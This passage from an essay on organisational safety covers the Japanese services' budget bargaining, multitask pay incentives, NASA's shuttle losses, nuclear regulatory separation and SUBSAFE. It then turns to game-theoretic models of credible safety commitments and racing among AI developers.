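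### Could foreign threats explain these choices?

A country with two dangerous rivals may need to arm against both, in which case a bargain between its army and navy isn't needed to explain why it does. Japan's ministers wrote in 1936 that the Soviet Union had reinforced its Far Eastern forces more than was warranted. Naval officers gave similar reasons for their plans. Aizawa quotes Shigeru Fukutome, who led the navy's push to revise the defence policy, as saying that relations had worsened so much since Japan seized Manchuria that planners could no longer ignore Britain and the Netherlands as possible enemies.

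Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, examines Japan's decision to leave the naval treaties. He argues that the navy did its duty by opposing the treaty limits, which endangered Japan's security by the mid-1930s. The government, in his view, had a duty to put diplomacy first but failed to do so because of faults in civil-military relations that dated back to the early Meiji era, in the late nineteenth century. The announcement of a talk he gave that year, Meiji University's *Workshop with Dr. Lionel Fatton* (2017), adds that the American threat was limited and that the government overreacted to it.

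So Fatton's argument only partly supports the objection. A foreign threat explains what the navy asked for, but not why the government agreed. His argument is also a problem for Snyder, because it implies that the navy prevailed over weak civilians without needing to trade anything with the army. Each service might have overpowered the government separately, and the result would look just like a logroll.

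Some evidence can help separate these explanations. If threats drove policy, officers in both services should have roughly agreed on which enemy was more dangerous. But Stein reported that the navy thought the Soviet Union harmless unless attacked, while the army thought Britain too weak to fear. Each service played down the enemy that justified the other's budget. Soldiers know more about armies and sailors about fleets, which could explain some of the disagreement, but probably not why it was so symmetrical.

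A programme that responds to a threat should change when the threat does. Aizawa quotes Germany's naval attaché in Tokyo, who was surprised to find in June 1936 that the Japanese navy now saw Britain as its main enemy. Six months earlier it had thought only of the United States. In August the ministers still measured the fleet against the American one. Aizawa argues that the navy made its southward doctrine more expansionist in the 1930s to justify building ships. Officers may have sincerely changed their minds about Britain, but they wanted a bigger fleet both before and after the change.

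The timing of public warnings is weaker evidence, because a service that faced a real danger would also campaign at budget time. *Time* reported that in 1934 the army printed 160,000 copies of a pamphlet on the danger from the Soviet Union and the United States, just as officials were preparing the next budget. *Return to great power competition*, a study of the navy's public relations, finds that the navy began arguing its own case in public from mid-1933, the year before it demanded new treaty terms.

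The best evidence of a bargain would be a record in which one service accepted the other's programme on condition that its own went ahead. Kurono's account comes close. The services rejected each other's order of priorities, and then their highest authorities jointly wrote a policy that included both. That joint policy is hard to explain if each service could overpower the civilians on its own, since neither would then have needed its rival's agreement. The account does not show what either side promised in return, and they may have agreed only to leave each other alone.

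In the 1930s Britain faced threats from Germany, Italy and Japan, which were at least as alarming as those Japan faced. In 1934 a committee of British officials and service chiefs named Germany as the main long-term danger, and the cabinet moved money towards the air force at the expense of the army and navy. Unlike the Japanese cabinet, the British cabinet could overrule its armed services. The countries differed in many other ways, but the contrast suggests that having several enemies does not by itself stop a government from setting priorities.

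Threats and bargaining may also have mattered at different times. In *Imperial Japan, civilian control, and democratic reversal*, Pida-Reese (2026) argues that Japan's civilian leaders deliberately gave the military more power because they feared Russian expansion, when their own control over it was weak. On this account, an earlier threat helped create an army and navy that nobody could overrule. A smaller foreign threat in 1936 might then have made little difference, because the two services could still have rejected any decision to favor one over the other.

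## Two priorities inside one unit

A priority conflict is a clash between two goals that the same people or the same unit must serve. An engineer who has to finish a part by Friday and also make sure that it won't crack faces such a conflict, and she has nobody to bargain with. Japan's army and navy, by contrast, were rival units, each with leaders whose job was to argue for one programme. Four tests help to distinguish a priority conflict from a contest between rival units.

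| Test | Rival units | Two priorities in one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Who carries each goal? | Different people, with a leader for each goal | The same people carry both |
| Does each goal have its own budget? | Yes, so everyone notices a cut | No, and money or time can move between goals without a formal decision |
| Who can block a decision or leave? | Either unit can refuse its consent | Individuals can object or resign, but neither goal has a veto |
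| Can a common superior settle the matter? | Often not, or only at a high political price | Yes, usually the unit's own manager |

The answers can be mixed, and job titles can be misleading. If a company's safety team has its own name and head, but a product manager pays the team's salaries and can overrule it, the company is closer to a single unit than it looks.

Rival units tend to promise too much, because each goal has an advocate who will not accept a cut. In a single unit, the manager can settle the conflict at any time, but may settle it the same way every time without noticing. People see a missed deadline at once, whereas a skipped inspection usually has no visible result. Suppose an inspection takes a day and finds a fatal fault once in 200 times. A manager who skips ten inspections saves ten days and has about a 95% chance of missing no fatal fault. Her record will probably look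 better than that of a colleague who inspected everything. In this way, a unit can come to neglect the less visible goal even if everyone in it values that goal.

Rival units need a superior who can choose between them, but a neglected goal inside one unit may need a defender with some independence. Appointing such a defender partly divides the unit, making it more like two rival units.

### When pay follows output

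Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why most employees earn a fixed wage when economic theory implied that employers should tie pay to results wherever they could measure them. They argued that most jobs contain several tasks, and employers can measure only some of them. If a school pays teachers by test scores, for example, teachers may neglect curiosity and writing to drill what the test covers.

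Applied to safety, a simple version of their model is:

Pay = w + ax + by

Here w is a fixed wage, x is measured output and y is safety effort. The employer pays a for each unit of output and b for each unit of safety effort. Suppose that an hour of work produces one unit of either, and that the two efforts are perfect substitutes, so that how tired the worker gets depends only on her total hours. Moving an hour from safety to output then changes her pay by a − b without making her more tired. If a exceeds b by even a cent, she will spend all her time on output. Employers can seldom measure safety effort, so b is usually zero, and any bonus for output will then lead her to neglect safety entirely.

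Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people will do some work without a bonus, because they enjoy working up to a point. Up to that point, a worker on a fixed wage doesn't mind how she divides her time and will divide it as her employer asks.

A hypothetical engineer is content to work 40 hours a week. Working T hours, when T is more than 40, costs her (T − 40)² dollars in discomfort. Her work is worth 10xy dollars to her employer, where x measures output and y measures safety, so it is worth nothing unless she provides both.

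| Pay scheme | Hours on output | Hours on safety | Value to employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage only | 20 | 20 | $4,000 |
| Wage plus $20 per hour of output | 50 | 0 | $0 |
| Wage plus $20 per hour of either | 25 | 25 | $6,250 |

With a bonus, she works 50 hours, the point at which it would take $20 to make up for the discomfort of one more hour. The employer who rewards only output gets ten more hours of work but nothing of value. Rewarding output and safety effort equally would be best, but an employer who can't measure safety effort does best with the fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for any case in which the unmeasured task is essential and the two kinds of effort are perfect substitutes.

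An employer could reward safety using an indirect measure, such as months without accidents. But the model implies that rewards should be weaker when the measure is noisy, as accident counts are, or when workers dislike risk. Workers can also lower the count by not reporting accidents.

When the two efforts compete only partly, weaker rewards for output can still make sense. If the employer can measure output exactly and safety not at all, Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula reduces to:

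a = B₁ − kB₂

B₁ is the value of another hour on output, B₂ is the value of another hour on safety, and k is the number of safety hours lost for each hour added to output. If B₁ is $10, B₂ is $8 and k is one half, the best bonus is $6. Work on one task can also help the other, as when early testing saves repairs later. If each extra hour on output added half an hour of safety work, k would be minus one half and the best bonus would rise to $14.

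The model has two other remedies. Employers can restrict the competing activity when they can't reward the one they want. Holmstrom and Milgrom's example is a ban on personal phone calls at work, and a rule that no part leaves the factory without an inspection has a similar effect. Employers can also put easily measured tasks into one job, with strong rewards, and hard-to-measure tasks into another, with weak ones. This is an economic argument for separate safety staff. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that employers can't divide work as freely as this assumes, since the same person often decides both how fast to go and how much care to take.

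The evidence comes mostly from sales and franchising, which are quite different from preventing disasters. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants usually received no bonus for sales or profit. According to the model, companies withhold these bonuses so that managers don't neglect the long-term value of restaurants they don't own.

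The assumptions can also fail in ways that matter more for dangerous work. Engineers may care about safety for its own sake, which acts like a positive b that no employer pays. The employer in the model wants both goals and knows what each is worth, but real managers may be under pressure themselves. Most importantly, the worker in the model knows when she is giving up safety, while many people at NASA, the US space agency, believed they were not giving it up.

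### How Challenger's engineers came to accept damage

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters, past the rubber O-rings that sealed it. NASA had known for years that gas was eroding these rings.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2015) attributes the decision to what she calls the normalization of deviance, rather than to managers who knew the danger and gambled. People inside an organisation repeatedly find something that breaks their own standard, decide that it is tolerable, and come to see it as normal.

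The booster's designers had not expected any erosion. When it first occurred, engineers analysed the damage, concluded that the joint could tolerate it, and kept flying. From then on they treated erosion as normal for the joint, and compared new damage with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design. Small increases compound under such a rule, so if each approval allows damage a fifth worse than the last, the tenth allows about six times as much as at the start.

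The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how NASA missed its best warning before the earlier loss of *Challenger*. In January 1985 a shuttle flew after three unusually cold nights on the launch pad. Gas eroded the first O-ring in a joint and reached the backup behind it. Engineers realised they needed data on how cold affected the rings, but they gave the work low priority because the backup had survived and such cold seemed unlikely to return. In the month before *Challenger*'s launch, officials closed the joint's entry in their problem-tracking system.

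The evidence looked weaker at the time than it does now, because several good flights often followed a bad one. *System Effects*, a later chapter by Vaughan, adds that the shuttle was really an experimental craft on which many parts did not perform as expected on every mission, so one more anomaly did not stand out. NASA staff also followed every prescribed procedure, according to *Astronomy*. This case differs from decoupling because people did what the policy required, but the standard they applied had shifted.

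The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in the cold. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* notes that the engineers lacked the data to persuade NASA's managers. This was partly because nobody had prioritized the tests in 1985. So normalization and pressure to launch are compatible explanations. Because damage had been accepted for years, the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, instead of the managers having to prove that it was safe.

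### Columbia and the launch date

NASA lost the shuttle *Columbia* and all seven astronauts aboard on 1 February 2003. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and made a hole in the left wing, and hot gas entered through it when the shuttle returned to Earth sixteen days later. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on about a tenth of the flights for which NASA had usable pictures. The design did not allow for foam loss either, but managers had come to see the damage as a repair job.

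They were also short of time. NASA had set 19 February 2004 as the launch date for Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, and headquarters gave employees a screensaver that counted down to it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that by December 2002 the schedule had no spare days left. Managers had planned holiday work and a third daily shift but still expected to be one or two months late.

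In October 2002 foam had hit one of the boosters on another flight. NASA had always classed foam loss from this part of the tank as an in-flight anomaly, which required a proper answer. This time managers recorded it as a task due after the next launch, then moved the deadline to after *Columbia*'s flight.

While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers asked three times for pictures of the wing, and managers did not get them. The engineers' 40-minute briefing on the damage became a three-minute item at the mission managers' meeting. Linda Ham, who chaired that meeting, had looked up the argument for flying after the October foam strike and told a colleague by email that it "was lousy then and still is". But her concern was whether the foam would delay the next launch. The board concluded that the programme's concern about the strike on *Columbia* was mostly about the schedule.

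The board also reported that staff received praise for each spare day they found in the schedule. This resembles the situation in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, with praise in place of a cash bonus. Managers could count the days a worker saved but had no similar measure of the risk she avoided.

The board found that NASA's commitment to the launch date influenced many decisions in the months before *Columbia*'s flight. It was less sure about the foam, writing that the commitment "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the October strike and the one on *Columbia*. Managers had tolerated foam strikes for many years before anyone set a date for Node 2, so the schedule can't be the whole explanation. The schedule better explains why they didn't pause to reexamine the problem after October. NASA also had little slack to absorb a delay. Warwick reported in FlightGlobal that the board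 found the shuttle's budget and workforce had shrunk by 40% in the 1990s.

### Safety staff who depended on the programme

After *Challenger*, NASA set up a safety office at headquarters, and its space centres had safety staff of their own. NASA therefore met the first of the four tests, because people other than those who ran the shuttle were also responsible for safety.

The other tests give a different result. The shuttle programme paid the centres for safety work out of its own budget, so the inspectors' jobs depended on the managers they inspected. One official at Johnson Space Center in Houston represented the centre, the programme and headquarters on safety, and his duties included independently assessing his own activities. The programme's manager was responsible for cost, schedule and safety, and had one person on his safety staff. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation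 Board, safety staff attended the meetings about the foam strike but were largely silent.

The board called for an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body able to waive them. It would decide what counted as an anomaly and check for itself that each shuttle was ready to fly. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. According to Warwick, board member Stephen Turcotte told reporters that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins".

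These powers are a sensible response to normalization, because a programme can't relax its standard one flight at a time if somebody else controls the standard. But the engineers in Vaughan's account were mostly sincere, so an independent body that reviewed the same reassuring data for twenty years might drift in the same direction, even without a deadline.

NASA created a technical authority after the Columbia accident. In July 2005 the first shuttle to fly again lost another large piece of foam, and NASA grounded the fleet for almost a year. Before the next launch, the chief engineer and the head of safety both recommended against flying until engineers had redesigned more of the foam. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them. He accepted a risk to the vehicle, reasoning that the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Whether or not Griffin was right,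 he heard the objections and made a deliberate trade-off.

The shuttle flew 22 more missions after *Columbia* without losing a crew, but that is weak evidence that safety had improved. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about two in three.

### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

The United States went further with nuclear power by splitting the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in two. In 1954 Congress had made the AEC's five commissioners responsible for both encouraging a civilian nuclear industry and regulating its safety.

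The AEC had tried a milder form of separation first. From 1961 its regulators had their own director and could refuse a licence, but the division that developed reactors controlled the safety research they needed to make that decision. Milton Shaw, who ran that division, gave priority to the breeder reactor, a new type designed to produce more fuel than it used, over research on the safety of ordinary plants. In public hearings in 1972 and 1973, some of the AEC's own experts doubted whether emergency cooling systems would work as its rules assumed.

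Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation the following January, with its own budget and research office, and a separate agency took over developing nuclear technology. The split was made partly for safety and partly because, after the oil embargo of 1973, the government wanted one agency to run its energy research.

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. About half of the core melted, although little radiation escaped. A presidential commission under John Kemeny found that the NRC was still preoccupied with licensing new plants and paid too little attention to the ones already running. The commission thought some of the AEC's promotional attitude had survived the split. Many of the NRC's staff had come from the AEC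 and kept their habits.

Eighteen months earlier, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the cooling water. They recovered in time, but nobody made sure that the operators at Three Mile Island knew about it. The reactor's manufacturer, which had no part in the split, also failed to pass on the lesson, so the accident is not evidence that the split made things worse. It does show that a regulator with a clear mission can still miss a crucial warning.

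Others have complained that the NRC is too cautious. An agency responsible only for safety gets blamed for accidents, but seldom for power stations that don't get built. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. Congress kept the regulator separate but asked it to give some weight again to the use of nuclear energy.

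### SUBSAFE

The US Navy kept production and safety in one organisation but gave safety its own authority. In April 1963 the submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep-diving test with 129 people aboard. Two months later the Navy began SUBSAFE, a programme meant to keep seawater out of submarines and let a crew bring a flooding boat to the surface.

Managers of submarine programmes are responsible for cost and schedule, but they don't control the safety requirements. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, a manager who wants to change a requirement needs approval from both the organisation with final technical authority and the one that checks compliance. When SUBSAFE began, the Navy also limited how deep each existing submarine could dive and how it could manoeuvre until independent certifiers had cleared it. A delay in certification therefore restricted the Navy's use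 of its boats and did not put more sailors at risk. At NASA, by contrast, an unresolved foam problem did not stop the next launch.

By the four tests, SUBSAFE is a hybrid. Its safety staff are separate, have considerable protection from budget pressure and hold a veto, but everyone still belongs to the Navy, and a common superior can settle disputes. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. In the next forty years it lost one, USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which had not received full SUBSAFE certification. The improvement is too large to put down to luck, though better steel, designs and training must account for some of it.

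The board also praised the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit organisation that independently verified rockets for the US Air Force. The launches it checked failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The rockets and customers may have differed in other ways, so independent checking may not explain the whole gap. The board chose its examples for their good safety records. It did not look for organisations that had accidents despite having separate safety authorities, so its comparison can't show how often this arrangement fails.

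SUBSAFE's narrow scope is an advantage that other organisations may find hard to copy. Engineers know which pipes, valves and welds keep the water out, so they can write requirements for each part and inspect it. A separate authority has a harder job when experts disagree about what a dangerous failure would look like, as they often do with advanced AI models.

### What separation loses

People who build something learn about its problems first. A separate safety team hears about them later and in less detail, sometimes only after the builders have decided what is worth reporting. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety staff had to argue in committee against people who almost always had more information and more capacity to analyse it. Inspectors can learn more by working alongside the builders, but they may come to share the builders' assumptions. The board worried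 about this at Kennedy Space Center, where the inspectors belonged to the department that prepared the shuttles.

Separation can also reduce safety staff's influence over design. At NASA, the specialists who study how a whole system can fail worked apart from the mainstream engineers, and the board found they had too little effect on what those engineers built. A separate team that reviews a finished design is too late to make cheap changes, and may have to choose between approving a flaw and demanding an expensive delay. Builders may also take less care if they think safety is someone else's job. The Navy's nuclear propulsion programme avoids some of these problems by making the engineers who own the technical requirements responsible for safety too, instead of leaving it to outside inspectors.

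A separate authority can reduce these losses if it has its own engineers and test facilities and sees problem reports before the programme has sorted them. The organisation then pays two groups to understand the same machine, and in a year with few problems the second group looks like waste. In the years before the *Columbia* accident, NASA cut the number of mandatory inspections by more than half as it tried to make the shuttle cheaper to run.

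## What makes a commitment credible

An organisation that has promised to spend money on safety may want to cut that spending in a year when nothing goes wrong. Customers, regulators and employees who rely on the promise want to know beforehand whether the organisation will keep it in such a year.

Suppose a developer says in January that it will test its next model for six weeks before releasing it. If this is only a plan, the developer can change it when circumstances change, and nobody has grounds to complain. If it is a prediction, a release after two weeks would make it wrong. If it is a promise, anyone who relied on it has grounds to complain if the developer releases the model early. Economists use "commitment" for something stronger. A developer commits itself when it changes its later options or incentives so that it will have reason to finish the six weeks when the time comes. By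 this standard, many safety commitments are only promises, and outsiders have to judge separately whether to believe them.

### Why sincere promises fail

People can break a promise they meant to keep. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explained how this happens to governments. The best plan today may include a later step that is no longer the best choice when the time comes. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

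"Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where the government doesn't want anyone to live. The government could say that it will never build dams there, and if people believed this, they would build their houses elsewhere. But they know that once the houses exist, the government would rather pay for dams than let the houses flood. So they build on the flood plain anyway, and the government ends up building the dams.

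Inflation works in a similar way. In Kydland and Prescott's model, unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than people expected. A government that has promised stable prices is therefore tempted to let prices rise. People expect this, so prices rise without any fall in unemployment. Bank regulation and taxation have the same problem, according to Money and Banking's *Time Consistency*.

A developer's promise to test for six weeks can fail for this reason too. In January the promise helps the developer recruit careful researchers, win cautious customers and persuade lawmakers to leave it alone. By June the developer has most of those benefits, so it has less reason to accept the delay that testing requires.

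Kydland and Prescott stressed that the problem arises even when policymakers consider the whole future, because nothing makes them take account of how their choices today shaped what people expected yesterday. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that it arises even in a society where every household has the same tastes. Similarly, a company with one owner whose values never changed could still face it.

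### Two kinds of credibility

In 1991 the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle distinguished two reasons to believe a promise. The promiser may still want to keep it when the time comes (motivational credibility), or may be unable to break it (imperative credibility). A developer's promise to test its models has motivational credibility if the developer would lose its largest customers by skipping the tests. A promise to delay releasing a model would have imperative credibility if an outside body held the only key needed to release it.

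In the 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling studied how people can make their promises and threats believable. The United States was threatening nuclear war to protect its allies, even though such a war might destroy the United States. Schelling argued that a country could make its threats believable by removing its own options, or by making it very damaging to back down. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, quotes his advice to leave "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion". American troops in West Berlin were too few to stop a Soviet attack, but Schelling thought their deaths would make it very hard for an American president to stay out of the war.

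Those troops gave a reason not to back down but left it possible, so the credibility they created was motivational. Truly imperative credibility is rare and usually depends on somebody else. If an outside body controls a model's release, the commitment's credibility depends on whether that body can resist pressure from a developer that wants the model released.

### When a developer will keep its promise

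Consider a developer that has promised to stop work on a dangerous model and cares only about its own gains and losses. It will keep the promise if:

pL ≥ G

G is what it gains by continuing, p is the chance that outsiders detect the breach, and L is what it loses if they do, which might include cancelled contracts, fines and new regulation. The figures below are invented, and their unit could be hundreds of millions of dollars.

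| Situation | Gain from continuing | Expected penalty | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders detect half of all breaches | 10 | 0.5 × 12 = 6 | No |
| Outsiders detect nine in ten | 10 | 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 | Yes |
| A close rival appears | 15 | 10.8 | No |
| Staff may also leave | 15 | 10.8 + 0.5 × 10 = 15.8 | Yes |

Better detection makes the promise credible at first, but not after the rival appears, because the developer would lose only 12 even if detection were certain. If nine in ten breaches were detected, L would have to rise to almost 17 for outside penalties alone to make the promise credible again.

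The effect of a close rival has some experimental support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. Executives have more at stake and answer to more people, so the experiment is better evidence that falling behind matters than of how large the effect is.

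In the last row, staff make the promise credible again because they can see a breach from inside, whether or not outsiders notice. The example assumes a 50% chance that important researchers would leave, a loss of 10 for the developer. A divided company can therefore be more believable than a united one if the people who care about the promise are hard to replace. The margin is thin, because the developer would continue if the chance of researchers leaving fell below 42%.

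Internal division can also end a promise. The leaders who made it may lose a vote or retire, and the new ruling coalition can cancel it publicly instead of breaking it in secret. Everyone then knows, so p is 1, but outsiders may object less to an announced change than to a breach they uncovered. If L falls to 4 and the researchers who would have resigned have already left, the whole penalty is 4, which is too small to protect the promise even without a close rival.

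Kydland and Prescott noted that people revise their expectations as soon as a new administration takes office with different priorities. Outsiders can also allow for such a change before it happens. If they think there is a 30% chance that a promise's supporters will lose control before it has to be kept, they should not be much more than 70% confident that it will be kept, however sincere those supporters are now.

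### Costly signals

Outsiders often can't observe G or L, but they may still learn something from a costly signal, an action that a developer without the right intentions would lose too much by taking. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguished two ways for a country's leaders to send one. They can tie their hands, by arranging to suffer later if they don't follow through, or sink costs, by spending money now that they will never get back.

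As an example of tying hands, suppose a reputation for safety brings a developer extra sales worth 6, and the expected penalty for a breach is still 10.8. A developer that intends to stop can make the promise at no cost. One that intends to continue would gain 6 from the promise but expect to lose 10.8 later, so it does better not to promise. If outsiders caught only half of all breaches, however, the expected penalty would fall to 6, and a developer that intended to break the promise would lose nothing on average by making it.

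Now suppose the developer spends 8 on a safety laboratory. A sincere developer expects customers to trust it for many years, which is worth 20. An insincere one expects to lose that trust after its first breach, so trust is worth only 6 to it. It won't build the laboratory, so customers can tell the two apart. But the money is gone whatever the developer does next, so the laboratory does little to change its choice if G rises unexpectedly. Martin (2010) writes in *International Institutions* that scholars of international relations had often confused signalling with commitment before Fearon separated them.

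In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Real actions often combine the two kinds of signal. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, observed that mobilising an army costs money up front and improves the chance of winning, which makes fighting more attractive. When he modelled both effects, bluffing became possible.

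Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two kinds of cost by asking when the sender pays and whether the payment depends on what it does later. Applied to a developer, his scheme looks like this:

| | The developer pays whatever it does later | The cost depends on whether it keeps its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Pays now | Sunk cost, such as building a safety laboratory | Reducible cost, such as a deposit that it gets back if it keeps its promise |
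| Pays later | Installment cost, such as funding outside evaluators every year | Tied hands, such as contracts that customers can cancel after a breach |

A promise to pay installment costs may itself lack credibility, because a developer that announces five years of funding may stop after two. The developer may need to tie its hands to make the promise believable.

In Quek's experiments, sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands made people more confident in a signal only when the cost was high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon report a survey experiment in which both of Fearon's signals affected how members of Israel's parliament judged a leader's resolve. These experiments measured what observers believed, not whether they were right, and none involved AI companies. If the results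 carry over, a low-cost safety measure will persuade few people unless the developer stands to get something back by keeping its word.

### The racing model

The earlier example simply assumed that a close rival raises the gain from continuing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how competition could wear down safety when each team wants to build a transformative AI first. Their assumptions are:

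- Each of n teams has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team wins safely. The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

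They then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by changing only its own. The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when:

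s = μ / (en)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, so that dropping all precautions is worth as much as the whole gap between the best and worst possible teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
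|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger, and so does a higher μ, which makes capability matter more than corner-cutting. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

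Knowing how capable each team is also increases the danger. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a level of safety suited to an average situation. When every team's capability is public, the leading team chooses its level of safety based on its lead over the runner-up, and it takes large risks if the two are close.

Nobody can measure μ or e for real companies, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also leaves out most of what matters about promises. Teams choose their level of safety once, all at the same time, so they can't respond to each other. They have no staff who might resign and no customers who might punish them.

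### What later models change

Later researchers have changed several of these assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues gave every team a payoff of zero after a disaster, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) interprets to mean that the disaster affects all firms equally. In *To regulate or not* (2019), by contrast, developers advance through many steps, and those that ignore safety move faster but bear the risk themselves. The paper's basic findings don't change when the damage spreads to others.

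*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who show that when an industry with a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of those resources go towards speed. This supports the racing model's usual result that more competitors mean more danger.

Researchers disagree about whether fear of a shared disaster restrains AI developers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it does not. If a rival is about to build the dangerous system anyway, a developer that waits faces the same disaster and also loses the race, so the risk gives it no reason to wait. This argument assumes that the rival will continue whatever the developer does. If one developer's restraint can lead its rival to slow down too, waiting does reduce the risk, and the developer has a reason to make its promise of restraint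 conditional on the rival's.

### Promises that depend on a rival

A conditional promise binds only if others comply. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Hassabis said he thought he would. Dario Amodei agreed, but added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. Anthropic has also made some of its own commitments depend on what competitors do.

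In the numerical example, the developer keeps its promise at G = 10 but breaks it once a close rival raises G to 15. A promise to stop if the rival also stops would apply only when the developer has reason to keep it. It commits the developer to less than an unconditional promise does, but is easier to believe.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study when two profit-seeking firms would restrain themselves without a government. Each firm chooses how fast to advance its capability, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, less than 1. While the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They avoid this risk if both pace, advancing at speed g from the point where capability and safety knowledge are level.

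A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. If it alone slows from racing to pacing, it gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth. If both firms slow down, each gives up only (1 − g)(α − β), because each benefits from the other's slowdown. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, a firm loses 1 if it slows down alone and 0.5 if both do.

Fudenberg and Koh compare these costs with an "effective hazard", a single measure of how much the risk of disaster reduces the value of racing. The firms can't sustain pacing when it is below 0.5, and racing by both firms at all times is no longer an equilibrium when it is above 1. At 0.9, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and two firms that start level both prefer pacing. In one of their examples, a leading firm slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival never slows. The leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its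 starting profit, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing from the start, so slowing down alone is a mistake.

The firms can solve this with conditional promises. Each promises to pace as long as the other has always paced, and to race forever after any departure. The threat works only if the firms can see each other's progress. If each learns what the other has built only when it deploys a model, a firm can break its promise and race undetected. With g = 0.5 and a lag of four months, it gains a lead equal to two months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing can survive only up to a certain lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could help by revealing progress before deployment.

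This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge of rivals makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because the teams can respond to that knowledge in different ways. In the racing model, a team that learns its rival is close can only cut its own precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that learns its rival has sped up can speed up too, and the prospect of this discourages the rival from speeding up. Which result applies to AI developers depends on whether they can react to each other before one gains a decisive lead.

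More transparency isn't always better, even when firms can respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never restart, and each firm suspects that its rival might never stop. If trust is low, both race until there is a disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can give each firm a reason to wait until it sees the other stop. Stopping first makes sense again only when detection is fast enough.

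A promise to stop only if rivals do becomes weaker as the number of rivals grows. If a developer will stop only when all four of its rivals do, and each independently stops with probability 0.9, the promise binds the developer about 66% of the time. The developer may also judge for itself whether its rivals have stopped, and it has a reason to decide that they haven't.

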